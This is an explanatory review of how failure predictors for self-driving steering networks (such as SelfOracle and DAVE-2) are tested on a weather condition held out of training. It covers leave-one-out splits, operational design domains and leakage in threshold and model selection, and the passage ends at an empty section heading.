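# Testing failure prediction in self-driving cars on a weather condition held out of training

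## Driving systems, failure predictors and unseen conditions

An autonomous driving system is software that drives a car without a human driver. In many research systems, one neural network turns camera images into steering commands. The network learns from recordings of people driving, and no set of recordings covers everything a car will meet. A network trained only on sunny days may steer the car off the road in heavy rain. Some researchers add a second learned system, called a failure predictor or misbehaviour predictor, to monitor the drive and raise an alarm before the car crashes or leaves the road. To test the predictor, they leave one operating condition (a state of the surroundings, such as rain, fog, snow or night) out of the training data. They then let the car drive in that condition and check whether alarms come before the failures.

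### Learning to steer by imitation

The best-known driving model in these tests is DAVE-2, from the chip maker NVIDIA, which Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) describe in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. They mounted three cameras behind a car's windscreen and recorded video together with a human driver's steering. Each training example pairs one image with the driver's steering command at that moment, written as 1/r, where r is the radius of the turn in metres, so driving straight ahead is zero. Training adjusts the network's roughly 250,000 parameters to reduce the average squared difference between its steering and the human's. Researchers call this imitation learning, or behavioural cloning. The training images have no labels for road edges or lane markings.

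DAVE-2 was trained on less than a hundred hours of recorded driving, which included fog, snow, rain and night. It then steered a car for about 98% of a typical trip between two New Jersey towns, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. The copies of DAVE-2 in the later weather tests have the same design, but their training images show only a simulated track in sunshine.

Newer research has largely replaced networks that predict steering directly from camera images. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat these networks as the early and narrowest form of learned driving, and review successors that plan a whole trajectory, often from several sensors. Many of the weather tests still use the older networks, partly for convenience. For *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, which introduced the failure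 predictor SelfOracle, Stocco and Calzana (2019) chose DAVE-2 and two similar networks because all three were public and could run in their simulator.

### How small errors become a failure

If DAVE-2 trained only on what the human driver saw, the car would slowly drift off the road. A competent driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few views from a car that has strayed, and the network has little chance to learn how to steer back. Bojarski and colleagues therefore added artificially shifted and rotated images, each with a steering command that would bring the car back into position within two seconds. In *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), Bojarski, Chen and colleagues describe an early trial with a small wheeled robot whose network was trained on shifted images but not rotated ones. The robot followed a path for a few tens of metres and then wandered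 off it. Adding rotated images fixed the problem.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes the problem mathematically. Suppose a learner errs with probability ε at each step, as long as it sees the situations the expert would have met. If errors had no effect on later steps, a run of T steps would bring Tε errors on average. But an error can lead the learner into situations unlike its training data, where it makes further errors, so in the worst case the expected number is of the order of T²ε. With ε = 0.0001 and T = 100, the two formulas give 0.01 errors and 1 error. The worst case is harsher for continuous actions such as steering. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that error can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even when the controlled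 system is stable. Expert data with good coverage avoids this, which fits NVIDIA's experience with the shifted images.

A tester can see such drift only by letting the network drive. In an open-loop test, the network receives recorded images and the tester compares its steering with the human's. The network's steering doesn't affect the next image. In a closed-loop test, it does. A simulator draws the view from the car's current position, the network returns a steering command, a model of the vehicle moves the car, and the simulator draws the next view. Real driving is also closed-loop, but *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) notes that, for safety, such tests are mostly confined to simulation. The safety concern is greater when the test is meant to make the car fail.

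In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) ran three public steering networks through 90 simulated scenarios, both open loop and closed loop, to measure how much the open-loop test misses. A network passed the open-loop test if its average steering error was below 2.5°, and the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre. The networks passed the open-loop test but failed the closed-loop test in 40, 57 and 53 of the 90 scenarios. The reverse happened twice in total, both times on a road too short for the drift to show. In one scenario, the steering error stayed below 1° on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre.

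At 30 km/h, a car whose heading is off by the 2.5° limit for 2.7 seconds travels 22.5 metres and ends up about a metre to one side. Errors can also point in different directions, and a later correction can cancel an earlier error.

For this reason, the weather tests do not count an inaccurate steering value as a failure. Stocco and Calzana add that the correct angle for a new scene is usually unknown and depends on speed. A network may reasonably steer half as sharply into the same bend at 30 mph as at 60. In their tests and most later ones, a failure is a collision or a departure from the track.

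### What a failure predictor does

In the most common design, the failure predictor receives the same camera image as the driving model but outputs only a single score, and an alarm goes off when the score passes a threshold. The alarm could hand control to a human or trigger a safe stop, so it has to come some seconds before the failure to be useful.

One way to build such a predictor is to train it on failures. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) trained a driving model on one third of their recordings from Swiss roads and ran it on another third. They marked a moment as hazardous if the model's speed or steering would differ from the human driver's by more than a set amount within the next two seconds, then trained a second network to predict these marks. "Failure" therefore means disagreement with a human driver, not a crash. The method needs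 recordings of the difficult situations, so it has no obvious way to learn about a kind of weather that nobody has recorded.

Stocco and Calzana start from the premise that unexpected conditions are, by definition, unknown at training time. If developers had images of them, they would use the images to train a better driving model. Developers do have plenty of data from ordinary driving, so SelfOracle learns only what ordinary driving looks like and treats departures from it as a sign of danger.

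The usual tool for this is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to copy its input. Its encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that list. The list is far too short to hold every pixel, so the autoencoder can copy well only by relying on regularities in its training images, such as where the road usually lies and how the verge and sky look. It copies an image that breaks those regularities badly, so the difference between the original and the copy, called the reconstruction error, serves as the measure of unfamiliarity.

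Stocco and Tonella, in *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tried autoencoder bottlenecks of 2, 4, 8 and 16 numbers per image. When the bottleneck is too small, the autoencoder reconstructs even sunny images poorly, which causes more false alarms. An autoencoder with too large a bottleneck may reconstruct unfamiliar images so well that they trigger no alarm.

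Stocco and Calzana ran DAVE-2 for four laps, and the failure predictor behaved as intended. The reconstruction error was low in sunshine. It rose moderately in light rain, when the car no longer kept to the middle of the road. It fell again when the sun returned, then passed the threshold in heavy rain at night, when the car drove off the road.

Failure predictors have also been built without autoencoders and for driving systems newer than DAVE-2. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani (2026) trained monitors for VAD, a network that plans trajectories. A monitor with access to VAD's internal activity scored 0.868 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One that used only the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path scored 0.924. Failure was again defined by distance from a reference path and did not require a crash.

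### Familiar and unfamiliar conditions

In this literature, the nominal condition is the ordinary one in which developers collected their training data, usually sunny daytime. A supported condition is any condition that the training data represent and the system is meant to handle, so a model trained in sun and at night supports both. An unsupported condition is absent from training. An out-of-distribution input is a single input, here an image, from a different distribution than the training data. Weather alone does not determine how unusual an image is relative to the training data. The first drops of a shower may leave the camera's view almost unchanged, while an autoencoder may poorly reconstruct an image of a rare bend in full sun if that bend appeared only once in its training data.

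An unseen condition can be good weather. Before a 2017 trade show in Las Vegas, NVIDIA's team tuned a demonstration car on its course during a rainy spell. Bojarski and colleagues report that the car drove worse when the sun came out and needed retraining on images with different lighting.

"Generalisation" has two meanings here. The driving model generalises to rain if it keeps the car on the road in rain without having trained on any. The failure predictor generalises to rain if it raises alarms there when the car is about to fail and not otherwise. An autoencoder that reconstructed rainy images as accurately as sunny ones would have generalised in the usual machine-learning sense, but it would be useless as an alarm. Stocco and Tonella therefore altered 60% of the driving model's training images, using changes such as artificial shadows and different brightness, to make it robust. They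 left the autoencoder's training images unaltered so that it would not learn to handle changes that should raise its reconstruction error.

The two networks can thus differ in what they tolerate, and a stretch of rainy driving can end in four ways.

| In the rain | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The car crashes or leaves the track | True positive: a correct warning | False negative: a missed failure |
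| The car drives safely | False positive: a false alarm | True negative: correct silence |

Stocco and Tonella describe two kinds of error in failure prediction. The monitor can raise false alarms when the driving model generalises better than it does, and it can miss failures when it generalises too far. In light drizzle, for example, the driving model may cope while an autoencoder that was never trained on raindrops reconstructs them badly and triggers a false alarm. If heavier rain obscures the lane markings, the driving model may fail while the autoencoder reconstructs the grey scene well and gives no warning. Missed failures are more serious because they can lead to a crash, while false alarms mostly annoy the driver. But a monitor that sounded an alarm throughout every rainy drive would never miss a failure in rain, so the score also has to include its performance during safe driving.

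### Leaving one condition out

Statisticians have long tested models on data held out of training. In leave-one-out cross-validation, they fit a model n times, each time leaving out a different one of the n cases, and check how well the model predicts the missing case. If eᵢ is the error on case i of the model fitted without it, the estimated error on a new case is the average (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)/n. Because each case is held out once, the estimate does not depend on a lucky or unlucky choice of test case.

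When cases come in groups, statisticians leave a whole group out of training at a time. In video at a dozen frames per second, for example, each frame nearly repeats the one before, so a single missing frame would be an easy test for a model trained on its neighbours. With five weather conditions as the groups, training would be repeated five times, each time without one condition, and would yield five scores and their average.

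Stocco and Tonella call their test "leave-one-out" and describe the approach as fairly common in testing driving systems. They trained DAVE-2 and the autoencoder on laps of a simulated track in sunshine. They then let DAVE-2 drive while the simulator increased the rain from 100 to 10,000 particles per second, eventually enough to send the car off the track. For each failure, they checked whether an alarm had sounded in the seconds before it, and they used further drives in sunshine to count false alarms. They held out only rain, never fog, snow or night, although they note that other combinations would have been possible.

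## Choosing the supported conditions and the one to hold out

Stocco and Tonella had no special reason for picking rain, which they call "just an experimental design choice." They say other permutations would also work, such as training on night and rain and testing in snow. They require only that the training data contain no examples of the test condition. Many conditions meet that requirement but don't make an informative test. In a thin mist, the car may never fail, so there would be no failures to predict. On a road that looks nothing like the training track, almost any predictor would raise an alarm.

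### How common the design is

Stocco and Tonella remark that leave-one-out is fairly common, but they cite no studies. The remark is true if they mean only that researchers often test in weather they left out of training. In *Predicting Safety-Critical Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Autoencoders*, Stocco, Weiss and colleagues evaluated the failure predictor SelfOracle by training three driving models on sunny laps and running them on three tracks in eight conditions, including rain, snow, fog, a day/night cycle, and that cycle combined with each kind of weather. *DeepGuard* (2021) describes another failure predictor, trained on ordinary driving and tested in rain, snow and fog in the same simulator.

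Tests of driving without a failure predictor often hold out weather conditions too. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, includes a "new weather" test, and *CIRL* (2018) reports results on it. In *Towards Generalizing Sensorimotor Control Across Weather Conditions* (2019), researchers took steering labels from one of CARLA's 15 weather settings and tried to transfer the driving skill to the other 14. A common benchmark for object detectors, which find cars and people in images, has sunny daytime images for training and clear nights, rainy nights, rainy dusk and daytime fog for testing. *Bridge* (2026) trains its detectors on the benchmark's 19,395 sunny images.

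Leave-one-out in the statistical sense instead trains on every condition except one, and fewer driving studies come close to that. The video dataset *ROAD* (2021) has a split with three night videos for validation and no night videos in training. Its overcast split has overcast videos in both training and validation, so it holds no condition out. *Multi-Modal Guided Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2026) trains on images of sunny days and clear nights, and fog and rain appear only in testing.

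Two studies vary which condition they add to training, but neither holds out each condition in turn. Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, trained versions of a detector on clear images plus one of fog, rain, night or snow, and tested each version in every condition. *survAIval* (2023) trained separate "expert" driving networks for rain, fog and night. Each did well in its own condition and worse in the others.

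Stocco and Tonella don't run a leave-one-out test either, since they train only on sun and test only in rain. Such a test would have added night, snow and fog to the training data. That could make failures harder to predict, because an autoencoder that has learned to reconstruct snowflakes and grey scenes might reconstruct raindrops well enough to keep its error below the alarm threshold. The driving model might also drive better in rain, leaving fewer failures to predict.

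### Seventy-five possible tests

Suppose a tester has five conditions: sun, night, rain, snow and fog. Leave-one-out gives five splits, one for each held-out condition. If the supported set can be smaller, the tester can train on any non-empty subset of the other four conditions. There are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 such subsets for each held-out condition, so there are 5 × 15 = 75 possible splits.

| Number of supported conditions | Possible tests | Example |
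|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Train on sun, test in rain |
| 2 | 30 | Train on night and rain, test in snow |
| 3 | 20 | Train on sun, night and fog, test in snow |
| 4 | 5 | Train on sun, night, snow and fog, test in rain |

Stocco and Tonella ran the first example and mention the second. Taken literally, the second has no sunny training data, which would be odd for a real car. Of the 75 tests, 28 have the same gap, and another 15 have no sunny training data because sun is the condition held out. In the remaining 32, the car trains on sun, perhaps with other conditions, and is then tested on a worse one, which is the kind of test most people would have in mind.

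Testing all 75 combinations of supported and held-out conditions would take only 30 trained systems, because a system trained on sun and night can be tested in rain, snow and fog without retraining. But Stocco and Tonella train a separate driving model and autoencoder for each of three tracks, which would bring the total to 90 pairs of networks. A leave-one-out rotation would need 15 pairs.

The list of five conditions also leaves out combinations such as rain at night. Combining day and night with clear skies, rain, snow and fog gives eight conditions and 8 × (2⁷ − 1) = 1,016 possible tests, so a tester has to choose a few of them.

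### Reasons for choosing a condition

Stocco and Tonella argue against choosing a test condition too far from the training data. If the training images show city streets and the test images show motorways, they write, finding a boundary between the two becomes quite trivial. They make a similar criticism of an earlier monitor that was trained on motorway scenes and tested on urban ones. In their own test, the car drives the track it was trained on, and only the weather changes, gradually.

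*ACDC* (2021), a set of real driving images in fog, rain, snow and darkness, includes only the stretches of each recording where the bad weather was intense, so that the images differ as much as possible from normal ones. This suits its purpose of testing whether a network can still interpret the scene correctly. A failure predictor has to separate rain the car can handle from rain it can't, so its test needs both.

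How far a condition is from the training data also depends on which other conditions that data includes. *LiDSeg* (Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues, 2026) measured how similarly different conditions alter an image's colour channels. The correlation was above 0.8 for fog, rain and snow, but only about 0.5 for night. Its networks, which label every pixel of a road scene, also transferred well among fog, rain and snow.

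The results of Shapiro and colleagues mostly agree. They scored their detectors by average precision, a measure of detection accuracy on which 100 is perfect. In fog, a detector trained on clear and rainy images scored 51.1, while one trained on clear and foggy images scored only 44.6. At night, the detectors trained on fog, rain or snow all scored between 21.5 and 21.8, while the one trained on night images scored 24.5. If driving models behave like these perception networks, holding out each of the five conditions in turn would be hardest with night. When rain, snow or fog was held out, the training data would still include two similar conditions.

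The held-out condition must also make the car fail, which new weather doesn't always do. In *CIRL*, driving models did about as well in CARLA's "new weather" test as in their training weather, but completed very few drives in heavier rain. Stocco and colleagues attributed SelfOracle's false alarms to bad weather that was too mild to make the car fail.

Whether a condition causes failures depends on the network as well as the weather. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, added fog, rain, snow and darkness to the same road images and ran three detectors on them. A detector passed if its F1 score, which penalises both missed vehicles and false detections, was at least 0.65. YOLO11s had the best score in clear weather, 0.782. With fog at half strength and low light at full strength, it failed with 0.643, while the other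 two passed with 0.663 and 0.667. But across all 4,201 weather settings, YOLO11s passed most often, in 3,007 settings, compared with 2,266 and 489 for the other two.

When Li and colleagues then used one detector's map of passes and failures to predict another's, the error rate rose from 0.95% to 34.5%. A tester therefore can't assume that rain that makes one driving model fail will make another fail.

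The simulator also limits the choice. For the SelfOracle tests, Stocco, Weiss, Calzana and Tonella added rain, snow and fog to a simulator from the online school Udacity. They had rejected recorded driving datasets because these contained no crashes or departures from the road. CARLA has rain and fog but, as Shapiro and colleagues note, no built-in snow, so they had to make their snowy images with an image generator. That doesn't help a tester who needs a car to drive through snow in a closed loop.

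Finally, a tester might choose the condition that matters most on real roads. Shapiro and colleagues cite figures putting 50% of road deaths at night and 14% in rain. These favour night over rain, although they don't account for how much people drive in each. But developers can record night driving on any evening, so they would normally include it in the training data for a car meant for public roads. Dense fog and heavy snowfall are harder to record, so the training data is more likely to lack them.

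### Kind, intensity and number of changes

Most of these studies split their data by kind of weather, so the split depends on what each weather name covers. In *ACDC*, "snow" means either falling snow or snow on the ground, and the team recorded fog only by day and without rain. The weather types overlap more in the CARLA settings of Shapiro and colleagues. Their fog scenes have precipitation of up to 7 on a scale of 100 and road wetness of 60 to 100, while their rain scenes have wetness of only 0 to 40. A tester who held out those rain scenes but trained on the fog scenes would have shown the networks very wet roads and a little rain during training.

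A split by intensity trains on the milder forms of one kind of weather and holds out the stronger forms. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, did this for an emergency braking system in CARLA. A network estimated the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and a controller used the estimate to brake. They trained the network and its monitors on precipitation between 0 and 20, out of CARLA's maximum of 100. In each test run, precipitation started between 0 and 10 and then increased. It passed 20 in 92 runs and stayed at or below 20 in the other 108. In one of the 92 wetter runs, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 metres and the car hit the one in front.

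This design is a good test of whether a monitor notices when rain moves outside the training range. The cutoff is arbitrary, though, since rain at 21 counts as unseen but looks almost the same as rain at 19. Cai and Koutsoukos counted an alarm as correct if precipitation had passed 20, whether or not the car was going to crash. Their tests also stopped well short of the heaviest rain, because precipitation could reach at most 60 with the starting values and rates of increase they used.

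The units make such results hard to compare. The SelfOracle researchers measure weather intensity in particles per second, from 100 to 10,000 for rain, 100 to 2,000 for fog and 100 to 800 for snow. Those ranges don't show whether the heaviest snow is worse for the car than the heaviest rain. *An Efficient Domain-Incremental Learning Approach to Drive in All Weather Conditions* (2022) uses physical units that a driver or a weather service could understand, with rain from 1 to 200 mm per hour and visibility in fog from 750 metres down to 30.

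Tests also differ in how many things change at once between training and testing. *Let Synthetic Data Shine* (2025) lists scores for Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, trained only on clear days. It scored 50.2 on clear days, 31.2 on clear nights and 12.1 on rainy nights, so darkness lowered its score by 19 points and adding rain lowered it by another 19. The benchmark has no rainy daytime images, so these scores don't measure the effect of rain alone. For a detector that has also trained on clear nights, like those in *Multi-Modal Guided Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Object Detection*, rain is the only new condition on a rainy night.

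If a test changes the town as well as the weather, a crash may be due to the weather, the streets or both. *Towards Generalizing Sensorimotor Control Across Weather Conditions* has this problem because it took its labelled driving from one simulated town and ran all its tests in another. CARLA's older benchmark avoids it by testing new weather, a new town, and the two together as separate cases.

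Real recordings made in different weather usually differ in other ways too. The detector that Shapiro and colleagues trained on every condition in *ACDC* scored 53.0 in fog and 32.3 in clear weather because the clear images contained more small and difficult objects. A simulator can remove this problem by replaying the same drive in different weather, as Shapiro and colleagues did in CARLA. Stocco and Tonella get a similar benefit from running the same laps in sun and rain, although the car's path may change once the rain affects its steering.

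For a first test of a failure predictor, the best choice seems to be a single weather condition that intensifies during the drive. The car can then handle the weather early in the drive but fails later, and only the weather differs from training. Stocco and Tonella's rain test fits this description, though they didn't choose rain for these reasons. Combinations such as rain at night could follow once the tester knows the effect of each condition alone.

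### Rain to learn and rain to refuse

Stocco and Tonella divide the inputs that a monitor may flag into three classes. Underrepresented inputs are in the training data but rare. Novel inputs are missing from the training data, but the system should be able to handle them. Anomalous inputs are outside what the system is supposed to handle, and the monitor should recognise and reject them.

Rain can belong to any of these classes. If a few of a thousand training laps are wet, rain is underrepresented. If none are wet but the car is meant to drive in ordinary winters, rain is novel. Rain so heavy that the camera can't see the road is probably anomalous for any car that steers by camera. Rain held out of training can't be underrepresented, but it could be either novel or anomalous. Stocco and Tonella's simulated rain may well change from novel to anomalous as it gets heavier.

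In either kind of rain, the car needs a warning before it fails, but what should happen afterwards depends on the kind. If the rain is novel, developers should collect the images and train both models on them. The autoencoder can be trained on the images alone, but the driving model also needs a steering command for each image, so a person has to drive through similar rain to record the commands.

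Stocco and Tonella automate the autoencoder's part. Their software looks for moments when the predictor raises an alarm although the car is driving well. It measures driving quality either by the car's distance from the middle of the road or by how much the driving model's steering varies when parts of the network are switched off at random. It then retrains the autoencoder to reconstruct the flagged images better, so similar scenes are less likely to set off an alarm.

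This could do harm when the car isn't meant to drive in heavy rain. It may still keep to its lane for a minute in a downpour, and the software would then treat the alarm as false and train the predictor to accept downpours. Stocco and Tonella acknowledge that training on anomalies the car happened to get through without failing could make the predictor less sensitive to similar ones, though they report that this didn't happen in their experiments.

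The distinction also affects what counts as a false alarm. An alarm during a safe rainy lap is an error if the car is supposed to drive in rain, but correct if the car is supposed to stop, even though no crash was coming. Stocco and Tonella avoid the question by counting false alarms only in sunshine. A tester who also counts them in the held-out rain must first decide whether the car should drive in rain.

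### Operational design domains

That decision is part of defining the car's operational design domain, the conditions in which its developers specify that it can operate. In *Physically Interpretable Probabilistic Domain Characterization*, Halin, Piérard and colleagues (2024) quote the engineering body SAE International's definition, which includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions. A developer could limit a car to certain streets, to daylight, or to rain below a certain rate.

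*Enhancing Safety Assurance for Automated Driving Systems by Supporting Operation Simulation* (Su, Kang and colleagues, 2023) says that a highly automated car should detect when it may be leaving this domain and bring itself to a "minimal risk condition" without human help. Pulling over and stopping would be one example. A failure predictor could help trigger that response, but it has a different job from a monitor of the domain's limits. When rain takes the car outside the domain but no failure is coming, only the domain monitor should give a warning.

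The operational design domain need not match the training data. A developer may intend a car to handle rain before having any rainy recordings, or may train it on snow and still forbid it to drive in snow. *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, 2022) treats training networks to cope with more conditions and warning when the car leaves the conditions it can handle as separate tasks. A held-out rain test can inform both, because it shows which of the driving model's failures further training would have to fix and how well the alarms protect the car until then.

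Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, write that the industry has common definitions but no standard safety thresholds for object detection in bad weather. They propose finding the limit by experiment, raising the intensity of fog, rain, snow or glare in an image until the detector's output changes. Averaged over seven such effects, Faster R-CNN first failed at 71.9% of full intensity and the YOLO detectors at about 43%. Pettersen and Zhu raise the intensity in small steps because they don't know whether a detector that fails at one level will also fail at every higher one. If it can work again at a higher level, a single rain limit would poorly describe when it is safe.

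If a developer sets a limit on rain intensity, splitting the data by intensity matches that limit better than splitting by kind of weather. The networks train on rain up to the limit and are tested on heavier rain. Cai and Koutsoukos split their data in much this way, with a cut-off at 20. A test with no rain in training suits a car whose developers left rain out of the supported conditions altogether.

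Even when the limit of the supported conditions is clear, a camera image may not show which side of it the car is on. CARLA sets its weather with 13 numbers, and Halin and colleagues show two images that look almost identical despite very different weather settings. They therefore trained networks to estimate a range of plausible settings from each image, with a probability for each setting. All nine versions were overconfident, meaning that the true weather fell outside the estimated range more often than it should have.

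## Keeping the held-out condition out of training and tuning

Stocco and Tonella require only that rain be "unseen at training time". A test can meet this requirement and still let rain affect the result, for example if the tester uses rainy drives to set the alarm threshold or to choose between two autoencoders. Machine-learning researchers call this leakage. It usually inflates a score because the system has been partly fitted to the test data. In a test of failure prediction it can also lower the score, because the autoencoder is supposed to be bad at reconstructing rain.

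### Training images

Keeping rain out of the training images is easy in a simulator, where the tester sets the weather. On each of their three tracks, Stocco and Tonella trained DAVE-2 on ten sunny laps, driven in both directions, and on recordings of the car recovering its position. They trained the autoencoder on images from one lap, because copying an image is much easier to learn than steering.

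Real recordings are harder to keep free of the held-out weather. A drive labeled "clear" may include wet roads or a few minutes of drizzle. If the driving model trains on such images, it will probably handle heavier rain before it fails. There will then be fewer failures to predict, and they will occur in heavier rain, where almost any monitor would raise an alarm. Rainy images in the autoencoder's training data would lower its reconstruction error in rain, so the predictor would miss more failures and look worse than it would in truly new weather. A predictor that learns from examples of failure, like the one by Hecker, Dai and Van Gool, would look better if its training data included rain, because it could learn what failures in rain look like.

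People or a weather classifier can check each recording before training to keep out the held-out weather condition. The tester should also assign whole drives, not single frames, to training or testing.

Retraining is a less obvious way for the held-out weather to get into the training data. Stocco and Tonella's software retrained the autoencoder only on scenes from sunny drives. If the software had also run during the rainy laps, the autoencoder would have learned to reconstruct the weather under test. A tester should therefore freeze both networks before the first rainy lap.

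### Image augmentation

Augmentation means altering training images to make a network less sensitive to the alterations. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) calls it "feature removal", because a network that trains on images of varying brightness learns to ignore brightness. If an alteration resembles the held-out condition, it can prepare the network for that condition without using any images from it. One of the paper's datasets has handwritten digits at six angles and holds out one angle at a time. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz rule out rotating its training images, because that would expose the network to the held-out angle.

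Stocco and Tonella altered DAVE-2's training images, but none of the alterations looks like falling rain, though the darker images may have prepared the network a little for dull light. In a test that held out night, the same brightness changes would be a serious leak, because the driving model would probably fail later and less often than one trained only on bright images.

They left the autoencoder's images unaltered to keep it sensitive to such changes. As a result, a deep shadow in sunshine can cause a false alarm if the driving model was trained on similar shadows but the autoencoder was not.

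A tester can list every alteration and remove those that imitate the held-out condition. Some driving models may not stay on the road without these alterations, even in sunshine, in which case it would help to report results with and without them.

### The threshold and other settings

Stocco and Tonella set the alarm threshold from reconstruction errors in sunny driving, accepting false alarms on about 5% of ordinary images. They kept this threshold after retraining, so rain did not affect it. A tester who instead lowered the threshold until an alarm preceded every crash in rain would get an excellent score in rain but learn little about how well the alarm would work in snow.

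The choice of autoencoder was less well protected. Stocco and Tonella combined the four bottleneck sizes, from 2 to 16 numbers, with two loss functions (formulas for the error that training reduces), which gave eight autoencoders per track. One loss was the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and the copy. The other, which they call the VAE loss, also trains the network to give similar images similar codes. They scored each autoencoder on the same rain runs, before retraining and after each of four kinds of retraining, which made 40 predictors. The average F1 score, which falls with both missed failures and false alarms, ranged from 44% to 91%.

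They then named the best setting from these experiments. In their discussion, it is 16 numbers with the VAE loss, but in a table caption it is 16 numbers with the squared-error loss. In the rain results, though, a predictor with 8 numbers had the highest average F1 score. The top few scores are so close that their order might well change with another set of rainy laps.

If the tester uses the rain runs to choose an autoencoder, rain is no longer fully unseen. No rainy image has changed the autoencoder's weights, but the tester picked it because it did well in rain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that selecting settings is itself a learning problem, at least as hard as fitting the network. In that sense, the system, including the tester, has learned from rain.

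The winner's score is also likely to be too high, because the best of many scores is usually partly due to luck. If 40 predictors are equally good and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score will be about 6.5 points too high on average. The real inflation is probably smaller, because all 40 were tested on the same failures and their errors would be similar. But there were few failures. On the Jungle track, the share of failures that the retrained predictors caught is always a multiple of 4%, which suggests that they had only 25 chances to raise a correct alarm and that one lucky alarm would add 4 points.

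Some of the differences are too large to be due to luck. Among the retrained predictors, those with 2 numbers had average F1 scores of 50% to 71%, and those with 16 had 86% to 90%. The results also allow a rough check of how much the leak mattered. If Stocco and Tonella had looked only at sunny drives and picked the predictor that cut false alarms the most, by 98%, they would have chosen one with 16 numbers and the VAE loss. Its F1 score in rain was 89%, just 2 points below the best of the 40.

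Rain had some influence on the predictor's design even before these comparisons. Stocco and Tonella started from the type of autoencoder that had been the best single-image predictor in the original SelfOracle study, which included rain as a condition. They also limited the bottleneck to 16 numbers after early experiments, but didn't say what weather those experiments used. Leaks of this kind are hard to avoid when a research group tests in the same simulator for years.

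### Tuning without the test condition

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules for choosing settings. They trained 45,900 networks on seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and held out one domain at a time. The accuracies below are for ordinary training, with no method for handling new domains.

| Rule | Where the tester compares settings | Equivalent in a rain test | Average accuracy |
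|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | Spare images from the training domains | New drives in supported conditions | 67.0% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | Each training domain in turn, after training on the others | Each supported condition in turn | 63.8% |
| Test-domain validation, or "oracle" | Images from the test domain | Other drives in rain | 68.9% |

Much of the difference comes from one artificial dataset of coloured digits, where the link between colour and label changes from domain to domain. Without it, the averages are 69.5%, 68.7% and 70.7%. But on the coloured digits, where guessing gives about 50%, the choice of rule can determine whether a method seems to work. Invariant risk minimisation, which was designed for such changes, scored 51.8% under the first rule and 70.2% under the oracle rule.

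Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't accept the oracle rule as a valid benchmark. They say researchers who use it anyway should label the results as such and limit their access to the test domain. They limited themselves to 20 settings per method and scored only the final version of each network, so that test results couldn't influence when training stopped. They also want the developers of any method to specify how to choose its settings. Stocco and Tonella's choice of the best predictor follows the oracle rule, and they state no limit on their access to the test domain.

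The first rule makes failure predictors hard to tune, because the car rarely fails in supported conditions. The tester can measure false alarms there but not missed failures, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would score best. Tuning therefore needs a condition, other than the held-out one, that makes the car fail.

The simplest remedy is to reserve a second unsupported condition for tuning. Stocco and Tonella could have driven the car in snow until it failed, scored all 40 predictors there, and chosen one. They would then have tested only that predictor in rain. Their simulator already had snow, so this would have needed more driving but no more training.

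*A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) turned this idea into a protocol with three datasets. The tester trains on the first, sets a threshold to separate the first from the second, and measures how accurately that threshold separates the first from the third. The tester repeats this with other choices of second and third dataset and averages the results. Using sun as the first dataset and choosing the other two from night, rain, snow and fog would give 4 × 3 = 12 combinations.

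Shafaei and colleagues trained a network to tell two image datasets apart, and it did so almost perfectly on new images from both. When they replaced the second dataset with a third, its accuracy fell to an average of 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. Testing on the second dataset overestimated accuracy most for the methods with more freedom to adapt to it. Even a simple autoencoder has some of this freedom. They noticed that unfamiliar images can have unusually low reconstruction errors as well as high ones, so they raised an alarm when the error was too far from a central value in either direction. They tuned both the central value and the permitted distance on the second dataset.

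They write that the second and third datasets should ideally have nothing in common. Fog would therefore be a poor tuning condition for a rain test, since *LiDSeg* found that the two change an image's colours in similar ways, and night would be better. Under their protocol, a detector gets credit for recognising a foreign image. For driving, this should change so that a failure predictor gets credit only if a failure follows.

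When the car supports several conditions, the tester can use nested leave-one-out:

1. Set rain aside.
2. Train every candidate setting on three of the other four conditions and score it in the fourth. Repeat until each of the four has been the tuning condition once.
3. Choose the setting with the best average and train it again on all four conditions.
4. Drive in rain once and report the score, whatever it is.
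5. Start again with a different condition set aside.

For five conditions and eight autoencoder settings, this takes 85 autoencoders and 15 driving models per track. Many of these can be used for tuning with two different held-out conditions. For example, networks trained on sun, night and fog can help with tuning by driving in snow when rain is held out, and by driving in rain when snow is held out.

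Nested leave-one-out may not find better settings than tuning on spare training images. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments, leave-one-domain-out did slightly worse. Nested leave-one-out is useful here because it tunes on failures without using the condition held out for the final score.

### Pretrained encoders

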